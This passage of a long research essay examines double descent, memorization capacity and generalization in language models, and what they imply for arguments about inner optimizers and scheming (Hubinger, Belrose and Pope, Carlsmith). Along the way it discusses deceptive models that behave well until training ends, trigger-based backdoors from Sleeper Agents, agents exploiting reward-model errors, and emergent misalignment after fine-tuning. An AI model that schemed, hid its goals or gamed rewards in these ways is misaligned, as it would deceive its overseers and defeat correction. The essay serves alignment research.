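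They partly disagreed about whether "overparameterized" means that a system could fit its data or that it does. Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity supports Shah's reading because it depends on the whole training procedure. A huge network that sees each example once may fit very few of them exactly, even if it could have memorized many more with more passes.

Another reason Shah treated evolution, rather than a person's lifetime, as the relevant training process is that he would expect it to produce an inner optimizer. The same question arises for language models, where showing that one stage of training reaches zero error isn't enough if a different stage produces the search process that people are worried about.

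### Locating the threshold

Belkin and colleagues doubted that every large network was past the interpolation threshold. By their rule of one parameter per training example per class, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for those networks.

Their rule seems to overestimate the threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a network with far fewer than a billion parameters fit 95 percent of ImageNet's labels even after the researchers had randomized them. The rule also gives an absurd threshold for text: a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to reach it.

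With next-token prediction, even defining the threshold is harder. Suppose ten documents in the training data open with "She asked for a cup of", and six continue with "tea" and four with "coffee". No model of any size can predict all ten correctly. The lowest average loss it can reach is 0.67 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), by giving "tea" a probability of 60 percent and "coffee" 40 percent. After a few dozen words, though, nearly every context is unique, so a large enough model could memorize most continuations if it were trained on them often enough.

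Pretraining usually doesn't bring a frontier model to interpolation, where it fits its training data perfectly. Min (2026) writes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that most pretraining still assumes a single pass over the data. In a single pass, the model predicts each text before training on it, so its training loss is effectively a test loss. But web text contains duplicates, and developers deliberately repeat high-quality sources, so a model may memorize a much-repeated passage while fitting the rest of its data only loosely.

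### How much a model can memorize

Even if a model saw its training data often enough, it might not have the capacity to memorize it all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small transformers on random sequences, which a model can only memorize. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits of information. They counted how many bits the trained model saved when used to compress the data. As they added sequences, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

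They then trained models on real text. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity. This is double descent in dataset size, with the threshold at the point where information equals capacity.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't settled. *How much do language models memorize?* cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits in even smaller transformers, but says its measurements aren't upper limits.

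The calculation also requires the amount of information per token of text that even an excellent model couldn't predict. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, extrapolated several training methods to unlimited data and got a loss of 1.89 to 1.96 nats per token, or about 2.75 bits. They suggest that this limit would be the entropy of text if the methods became optimal. Real models predict less well and would have more to memorize, so the shares in the table are overestimates.

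| Model and training data | Tokens per parameter | Share it could store at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share at 0.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion tokens | 39 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Min's largest model, 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.67 | all, twice over | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues' largest model, 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.14 | all, nine times over | all, twice over |

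Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model in 2024, on about 40 tokens per parameter. That is about twice the standard guideline of 20, which aims to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. According to Kim and colleagues, developers use up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter for models that need to be cheap to run.

The conclusion about Llama 3.1 405B doesn't depend on which capacity estimate is right. To memorize its training data, the model would have to store about 106 bits in each parameter, but a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16. Duplicates could change this only if they made up about 85 percent of the data. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so can have many more of them. One with a trillion parameters and the same data would have about 16 tokens per parameter and would still have to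 store 43 bits in each parameter. Shah's prediction was therefore right about pretraining on this scale.

### Repeating scarce data

This could change if developers run out of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. To find out what developers should do when they have more computation than data, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, repeating the data as often as was useful.

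Kim and colleagues found that, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, test loss rose when models made too many passes over the data or had too many parameters. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. When all the models made four passes, training loss fell with size while test loss eventually rose, which is ordinary overfitting. They note that their largest model had fewer layers than the next largest, which complicates the comparison. They didn't train anything bigger, so a second descent might appear at larger sizes.

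Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay separately for each model size. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, test loss fell steadily as size increased, even though the largest model was 140 times as big as the standard guideline recommends for so little data. They note that the steady fall agrees with the theory of linear regression, in which a well-chosen penalty removes double descent.

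Other work finds the same tendency to overfit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that the harm from repeating data grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model capacity to unique data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that a shortage of unique data harms larger models more, even with strong weight decay. Also training the models to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden reduced the loss further, by about 0.006 nats for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that a model trained the ordinary way can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on details peculiar to each training text, and that hiding tokens makes it rely more on patterns that generalize.

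Min found that noise in training matters too. SGD estimates each update from a batch of examples, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. With batches of 512 sequences, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did best after 8 passes over a billion tokens. With batches of 64, it did best after 20 passes and reached a lower test loss. Batches of 16 gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher test loss. Other changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, raised the best number of passes to 32. A model a tenth the size could make 240 passes before its test loss started rising.

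All of these methods work by delaying overfitting, and the researchers then choose the version with the lowest test loss, which comes before the model has fit everything it could. So these models can have far more capacity than they need to memorize their data and still not reach zero training error. Training at frontier scale may not even reach the point of lowest test loss. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years to get there with the best batch size, because small batches require so many sequential steps.

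The results also count against the idea that making a model larger leads training to the best available function. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single model trained with their tuned penalty would approach a loss of 3.43 as its size went to infinity. Averaging three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss. When they trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the original data and text generated by eight such models, it reached 3.36. A fairly small network could therefore represent a better function than ordinary training was predicted to reach at any size, but ordinary training didn't find it.

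### Fine-tuning and reward models

Fine-tuning is much closer to the double descent experiments, because the datasets are small, the models are huge, and developers often make several passes over the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies training on long worked solutions, a common way to teach models to reason in text. With the same amount of computation, training repeatedly on a small set of solutions worked better than training once on a larger set. The gains leveled off when the model predicted nearly every token in the training solutions correctly, which is close to zero training error in the sense that matters for double descent.

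Whether a model overfits in fine-tuning can depend on the measure used. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers written by people. Its loss on held-out answers started to rise after one pass through the training data, but more passes improved both the ratings people gave it and its scores from a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences.

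This can happen because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 in eight cases out of ten and 0.3 in the other two, where it gives a wrong word a higher probability. Its average loss is 0.65. After more training, it gives the right word 0.95 in nine cases and 0.0001 in the tenth. Its loss has risen to 0.97, but its most probable word is now right in nine cases instead of eight. The InstructGPT result isn't a double descent, because one measure got worse while others improved.

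Fitting the training examples more closely doesn't help on every kind of problem. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 passes. Its scores on problems like those in the training data rose until about the eighth pass, but its scores on other kinds of problems peaked after two to four passes and then fell. The scores on other kinds of problems are the greater concern for alignment, since a model with the wrong goal could do well on familiar problems and badly elsewhere. However, a drop in scores can also come from a loss of ability.

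Reward models overfit even sooner. People typically rank several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from every pair. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. OpenAI found that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because it trained on the same answers repeatedly. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this. *HelpSteer3* (2025) still limited its reward model, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to one pass of 94 steps because repetition risked overfitting. It used the version from step 80, which had the lowest loss on held-out data. A reward model like this could fit its training data perfectly, but its developers stop training before it does.

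### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either regime. The double descent experiments used fixed examples and labels, but in reinforcement learning the model is scored on answers it produces, so its data changes as it learns. In the discussion of Shah's objection, one commenter brought up AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. No network could memorize every possible game of Go, and the commenter suspected that any problem complicated enough to require manufactured data would leave an AI system underparameterized.

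The scores, however, contain far too little information to determine what the model computes. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, so ten million scored answers provide at most ten million bits. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could store more than 300 billion bits, even at 0.8 bits per parameter. If training also reuses a fixed set of prompts, the model may eventually get full marks on all of them, which is the nearest equivalent of zero training error. Many different policies could do this, and inductive bias would help determine which one training finds.

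Double descent still gives us little information about that choice, because it depends on how a model fits noise, while errors in a reward model are often systematic. An agent trained against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit these errors, as the newsletter issue containing Shah's objection mentions. A more capable agent might exploit them more thoroughly, and a second descent in image classification is not evidence against this.

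Developers also combine reinforcement learning with other kinds of training. One version of InstructGPT kept training on pretraining text while it learned from rewards, so some of its updates came from a dataset it couldn't memorize and others from reward scores that barely constrained what it learned.

### Where the 2019 inference could apply

In single-pass pretraining, the inference fails at its first step because the models never get near zero training error. But frontier models also have no spare capacity in pretraining, so the older argument from limited capacity, which double descent was supposed to replace, applies again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't memorize its examples individually has to share information between them, and that this makes it generalize. Pretraining therefore does put pressure on models to compress, although this could just as well produce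 a shared store of facts and heuristics as a search process. This case for inner optimizers doesn't depend on overparameterization, consistent with Shah's 2019 view that it shouldn't.

Pretraining on repeated data could meet Hubinger's condition if developers trained large models until they fit all the data. The experiments so far give them no reason to, because larger models did better only with a strong penalty on their weights. That penalty explicitly favors small weights, which is different from favoring short programs.

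Fine-tuning on a small dataset is the best match, since models really do come close to a perfect fit and many functions would fit equally well. However, the model starts from its pretrained weights, which changes what inductive bias favors. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from weights $w_0$ ends at the perfect fit closest to them:

$$w = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0)$$

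In the earlier example with features $(1, 1)$ and label 1, gradient descent starting from zero finds the weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Starting from $(3, 0)$, it finds $(2, -1)$, which fits just as well but has ten times the sum of squares. For a new input $(2, 0)$, the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 4.

To the extent that fine-tuning resembles this, it favors small changes to what the model already computes, whether or not the result is simple. A small dataset could redirect a search process that pretraining had built, but it would provide little pressure to build one from scratch. Hubinger's claim would also be hard to test by comparing fine-tuned models of different sizes, because a larger model has usually learned more in pretraining and could generalize better for that reason alone.

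Reinforcement learning is the training stage that most resembles the maze example in "Risks from Learned Optimization", because it rewards a model for what its actions achieve. It also leaves the most room for inductive bias to determine which goal a model learns when several would earn the same reward. But the claim that this bias favors simple goals needs evidence from reinforcement learning itself, because the double descent experiments measured errors on fixed labels and never compared policies with different goals.

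## Generalization as an argument against scheming

Hubinger took good generalization as evidence that training favors simple models, and argued that this makes deception more likely. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, used the same kind of evidence to argue that deception is unlikely. They mainly criticized the counting argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well until training ends. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

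### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form. A network must compute a fairly specific function to predict new data well, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside the training set. More functions overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit. It usually doesn't, so they conclude that one can't infer what training will produce by counting the possible models of each kind.

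The essay's example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits, a task from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about $1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ functions from pairs to sums. According to the essay, the training set had 992 problems. About $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these functions get all 992 right.

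Belrose and Pope wanted to know what share of these functions would also solve more than half of the remaining problems, but the number was too small for their software. One can approximate it. A randomly chosen function has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, so with $N = 10^8$ problems the share is roughly

$$2^N \times 19{,}999^{-N/2} \approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$$

Yet trained networks do learn to add.

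The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can compute more functions. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse, though a footnote limits this claim to one way of adjusting the initial weights and learning rate to the width. "Never" is too strong in general, because Nakkiran and colleagues found networks near the interpolation threshold that did worse than narrower ones. But the parody's conclusion is false even if test error peaks near that threshold, as long as large networks generalize well.

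*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks can represent functions that overfit. It used a method called poisoning, which trains a network to classify the training examples correctly and to misclassify a second set of examples from the same source. On points arranged in a spiral, an ordinary network had a test accuracy of 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks fit the training points almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was below 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. On photographs of house numbers, test accuracy was 97.1 percent with ordinary training and 28.2 percent with poisoning, though both networks fit every training image. In the spiral experiment, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they checked along SGD's path, but SGD reached none of them.

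### Functions and parameter settings

A small example shows what goes wrong in the parody. Suppose each input is three bits, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training set labels four of them: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Of the 256 functions from three bits to one, 16 fit the four labels. One of these gets all four unseen inputs right and four get exactly three right, so five of the 16, or 31 percent, get at least three right.

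Now suppose the model is a decision tree that checks one bit at a time, three times in a row. Each of its seven branch points can check any of the three bits, and each of its eight endpoints holds a 0 or a 1, which makes $3^7 \times 2^8 = 559{,}872$ settings. The tree can compute all 256 functions, but some functions have far more settings than others. If the tree checks the same bit twice on the same path, no input reaches some of its branches, and changing those branches doesn't change the function. Simple functions can leave more of the tree unused, so more settings compute them.

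The table counts the functions and settings that fit the training labels under two possible true rules. One rule sets the label to the input's first bit. The other, parity, sets the label to 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones.

| Unseen inputs right | Functions (either rule) | Tree settings, first bit | Tree settings, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12,492 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,960 | 240 |
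| 2 | 6 | 7,368 | 2,376 |
| 1 | 4 | 3,120 | 11,760 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,892 | 28,812 |
| Total | 16 | 32,832 | 43,200 |

If the true rule is the first bit, 59 percent of the settings that fit get at least three unseen inputs right. If the true rule is parity, only 0.6 percent of the settings that fit do, and two thirds of them get every unseen input wrong because they answer 0 to everything. Counting settings therefore predicts good generalization only if the architecture makes the true rule common.

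Neural networks have a similar imbalance. Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of parameter space around each solution in which the training loss stayed low. For the house numbers, this volume was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger around good solutions than around poisoned ones. Small differences in width can have this effect when there are many parameters. For example, a region that is 1 percent wider in each of a million directions has about $10^{4{,}321}$ times the volume.

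Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, later estimated such volumes as the chance of landing near a trained network when drawing weights from the distribution that training starts from. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they put the chance at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. A poisoned image classifier ended training with a smaller volume than an ordinary one, though its volume was larger for much of training. Scherlis and Belrose consider this broadly consistent with the "volume hypothesis", which says that training tends to find solutions that take up more of parameter space, as Mingard and colleagues' experiments had also suggested. They doubt the strictest version of the hypothesis, and they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

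Comparing one good solution with one bad one isn't enough to predict what training will find. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a good solution can have a small volume if many others generalize equally well, because their combined volume is what matters. Applying this to scheming would require knowing the combined volume of all the schemers that fit the training data and that of all the non-schemers that fit it. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, but so far they have tested it only on ordinary and poisoned networks.

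### Hubinger's count

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody counts in the wrong space. He prefers to count programs, written as very long strings of bits, all the same length. Suppose a simple rule that fits the data takes $n$ bits. A program that memorizes the data takes $2n$ bits, plus $m$ more to specify what it does on new inputs. The parody counts each way of filling in those $m$ bits as another overfitting model. But in a string of $2n + m$ bits, the simple rule leaves $n + m$ bits free, so $2^n$ times as many strings implement it as implement all the overfitting models combined. This count therefore favors generalization, for much the same reason as in the decision tree.

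Hubinger thinks the same kind of count favors deception. In his 2022 talk, he had argued that a deceptive model could have the shortest goal, but here he assumed for the sake of argument that the simplest aligned goal is shorter than any particular deceptive one. Suppose the aligned goal takes $a$ bits, making a goal long-term takes $l$ bits, and choosing a particular long-term goal takes $b$ more. Any choice of those $b$ bits gives a deceptive model, so the deceptive models together have a weight of $2^{-l}$, compared with $2^{-a}$ for the aligned one. If $a$ is 30, $l$ is 20 and $b$ is 15, each deceptive goal is 32 times less likely than the aligned goal, but there are 32,768 deceptive goals, so together they are 1,024 times as likely as the aligned goal.

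Hubinger therefore called the lack of overfitting "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely." He thinks training favors simple strategies that fit a lot of data, and he considers deception one of them. When a commenter asked why networks with more parameters generalize better, he answered that larger networks are more biased toward simplicity because their larger space of algorithms includes slower ones, so speed counts for less. He also repeated the circular inference from his 2019 footnote, this time to argue that larger networks must be closer to a simplicity prior.

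Another commenter objected that the calculation allows for only one non-deceptive goal. Many goals might be close enough to the intended one to earn high reward without being long-term. In the example above, about a thousand such goals of 30 bits each would cancel the deceptive models' advantage. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions make the model more complicated, and said his main aim was to show that a counting argument can be consistent with good generalization.

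### Belrose, Turner and Carlsmith

Belrose rejected the whole framework. She argued that giving short programs more weight isn't neutral, because it assumes that they are more likely. She also argued that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that one can restrict the calculation to algorithms of a fixed size, but Belrose didn't see how. Nobody has measured anything in a real network that corresponds to $a$ or $l$, so the calculation shows only what would follow if they had certain values.

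The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought the mistake was counting functions instead of the parameter settings that implement them. A draft of the essay had made this point more clearly than the published version. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said that the arguments he liked had always been about parameter settings. He also conceded that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count these settings effectively. Turner asked how Hubinger could then make such an argument at all. Belrose accepted that one could weight parameter settings by the distribution that training starts from, but wouldn't call that a counting argument, because it measures a real process instead of assuming that all possibilities are equally likely.

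Wentworth thought the essay had refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument. He believed a better version would rely on compression, as his own argument for learned search had. But he now tentatively doubted that search compresses anything in current architectures.

Carlsmith's reply is the strongest objection to the parody. He had put more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument, which doesn't assume that all models are equally likely. Its only claim is that if there are many ways to end up with a schemer, and we know little about what training favors, we should take the possibility seriously. For example, suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We can reasonably think he probably had Chinese food. We then learn that he also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many movie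 theaters as golf courses. This shows that Bob has preferences about leisure, but we still know little about what he likes to eat.

The lack of overfitting shows that training favors models with some property X. To conclude that scheming is unlikely, one must also show that schemers lack X. If X is simplicity, the argument that simplicity favors deception applies again. If X is behaving similarly on training and test data, a schemer may have it too, since it pursues the same goal on both. Carlsmith added that direct evidence of a bias against schemers would quickly outweigh any counting argument, and that he would like to see such evidence.

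This seems right. The parody shows that the number of functions is very little evidence about what training will find, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less. For that they need their other arguments, which propose candidates for X. They say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. But language models already respond very differently when someone adds the word "not" to a request. Belrose and Pope also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn, but models can carry out long chains of reasoning in writing.

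Hubinger cited experimental evidence from Sleeper Agents, a project in which he and others had trained language models to behave badly in response to a certain trigger. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Turner replied that the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose. The results are evidence about whether training removes existing deception, but only weak evidence about whether ordinary training would create it.

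### From low test error to good goals

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning favors networks that "generalize the way humans want." Test error on similar data can't establish this, just as it can't distinguish a rule about color from one about shape when every square is red and every circle is blue. A network that used only the last four digits of each number would get every problem in the addition task right but fail on five-digit numbers. If two rules disagree on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, a random test set of $n$ examples includes at least one disagreement with probability $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. If they disagree on one input in a billion, the probability for 100,000 test examples is about 0.01 percent.

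D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how much equally accurate models can differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on far more data, was much more accurate on altered images, but its accuracy still varied more on some types of altered images than on ordinary ones.

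The same result appeared in language models fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are. The models were about equally good at the task, but some relied on gender stereotypes about occupations much more than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance is an excellent predictor of test performance, even when the test data looks fairly different from the training data. This needn't conflict with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Models that score higher on ordinary test data can also score higher on unfamiliar data, even if models with the same ordinary score differ a lot on unfamiliar data. A difference in goals that didn't affect ordinary scores would be a difference between models with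 the same ordinary score.

An agent can also generalize well and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still skillfully navigated to the end and generally ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

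The agent had trained on many varied computer-generated levels, so it hadn't simply memorized them. It had learned to play the game, but its training data didn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These fixes are encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals to separate. The agent also made no attempt to hide its goal, so this is a case of pseudo-alignment rather than scheming.

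### When larger models rely on the wrong feature

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in which larger models had lower average error but did worse on a minority of examples. The researchers trained networks of various widths to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the men in the training data were blond, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue. Rare groups, such as blond men, were given extra weight in training. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the group it did worst on, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60 percent of theirs. Without the extra weight, networks of every width had high error on their worst group.

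Sagawa and colleagues think overparameterized networks tend to learn solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. They use a synthetic dataset of 3,000 training examples to show how this can favor the wrong feature. The intended features are so noisy that the best rule using only them would be right about 84 percent of the time, leaving about 480 examples to memorize. An irrelevant attribute is easy to detect and matches the label in 90 percent of examples, leaving only 300. A small model can't memorize these exceptions, and their extra weight means that errors on them add more to the training loss, so it relies on the intended features. A large model can use the irrelevant attribute and memorize the 300 exceptions. Its error on the worst group was about 55 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for the best small model.

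These were small models by current standards, and the effect depends on the data. When the exceptions were as common as the other examples, larger models did better on the worst group too. But the experiment shows that average test error can fall even as reliance on the wrong feature grows. It also suggests that this happens because a preference for memorizing less, which often helps a network find the true pattern, can lead it to a false one if the exceptions are rare.

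### Which solution fine-tuning picks

Recent work on language models tests more directly which of several possible solutions training produces. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. A model could fit such data by giving bad advice only on that subject or by behaving badly in general. Only questions about other subjects can distinguish between these two solutions.

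*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. To see whether a different route through training could lead to a less harmful solution, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs where the one that fit the training data better was also better aligned on other subjects. The largest difference between such runs shrank as they added evaluation questions, which suggests that it was mostly chance. In most cases, the better a model fit the harmful data, the more broadly it misbehaved. They tried these schedules on only one combination of model and dataset, so there may be other solutions that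 they didn't find.

The general solution doesn't apply equally to all prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 user prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts.

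Li and colleagues also rewrote harmful content in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. Other researchers had suggested that misaligned models share a single internal "misalignment direction", and that removing it makes them behave better. But when Li and colleagues took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Models that behave badly after different kinds of fine-tuning may therefore have learned quite different things.

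These results support Carlsmith's point that one has to find out what training favors. Fine-tuning often favored broad misbehavior over the narrower alternative, and how far the misbehavior spread depended on what the original model already represented as similar. However, the models gave harmful answers openly, so this isn't evidence that training favors scheming. Some of the effect may not involve learning a harmful goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some, perhaps because any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

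## Double descent in research on memorization and grokking

Some safety researchers have studied double descent to learn what changes inside a network when it stops memorizing its training data and starts to generalize. This work doesn't depend on any claim about inner optimizers.

### Storing examples and storing features

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which it called superposition. The network gives each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the directions overlap. This works well if features are rare, because they then seldom occur together and interfere.

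Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, suspected that networks memorize in the same way, since a single training example is as rare as a feature can be. The team, also at Anthropic, generated inputs with 10,000 features. Each feature was zero 99.9 percent of the time, so a typical input had about ten active ones, and they scaled every input to length 1. The network had to squeeze an input $x$ into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then reconstruct it:

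$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

When the network had only a few training examples, it overfit by storing the examples instead of the features. The pairs of numbers representing the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the directions of the features looked scattered. When there were many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest.

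Henighan and colleagues measured the change by calculating how much of the two-dimensional space each example had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{|h_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the direction of $h_i$, and the sum covers all the training examples. Ten examples spaced evenly around a circle have a value of 0.2 each. Applying the same formula to the columns of $W$ gives a value for each feature. With small datasets, the examples had the values expected of a polygon, and the features had low values. With large datasets, the five features in the pentagon had high values.

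Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither pattern was clear, and test loss rose before falling again. This double descent occurred without label noise, since each input was its own target. But two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the network can't reconstruct part of each input, and that part acts like noise, as omitted features do in linear regression. Test loss peaked at about 1.01, only slightly above the loss of 1 that a network would have if it always output zero. A network that has learned five of the 10,000 features can't get far below 1. Henighan and colleagues also found double descent in networks that compressed the inputs less.

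"Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent" includes comments from outside researchers. Adam Jermyn replicated the main result, but his test losses were as high as 5,000, and nobody could explain why they differed from the paper's. Jermyn also asked what determines when the network switches from storing examples to storing features. The switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. Changing the weight decay didn't move the switch, which is evidence against the hypothesis that the network runs out of room for examples because weight decay limits the size of its weights.

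Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, each active ten times as often, and found double descent at datasets a tenth the size. Hobbhahn attributed this to the smaller number of features, but Jermyn's result suggests that their frequency was responsible. Hobbhahn also found double descent in two other small networks, which imitated other parts of a transformer, and concluded that the transition is quite predictable if one knows the number of features and their rarity. In the simplest cases, one could read the memorized examples directly off the weights, but this was much harder in slightly more complicated networks.

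Hobbhahn hoped that understanding memorization would help people detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Another of Jermyn's experiments comes close to this case. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored it alongside four general features, in place of the fifth. A network can therefore memorize a particular input while generalizing on everything else. Schaeffer, who studied the conditions for double descent in response to the Anthropic paper, objects that memorization and generalization aren't the right dichotomy, and Jermyn's result supports this objection.

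In a LessWrong comment on the paper, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote it called the double descent "really just the cherry on the cake." The more important finding was that a network that looked hopelessly complicated turned out to have a simple structure when researchers looked for stored examples.

### Grokking and the unification hypothesis

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become perfect. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic with remainders. In division modulo 97, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 times 50 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The networks fit their training problems fairly quickly but did no better than guessing on new ones until much later in training, when they learned to solve those too.

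Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that this is the same process as double descent over training time. In their model, a network learns several patterns, each at its own speed. A quick heuristic generalizes well but may cover few cases. Memorization comes next and generalizes badly. A slower pattern generalizes well, and training eventually favors it. If pattern $i$ gets a share $p_i(t)$ of the training examples right at time $t$, training accuracy is

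$$1 - \prod_i \big(1 - p_i(t)\big)$$

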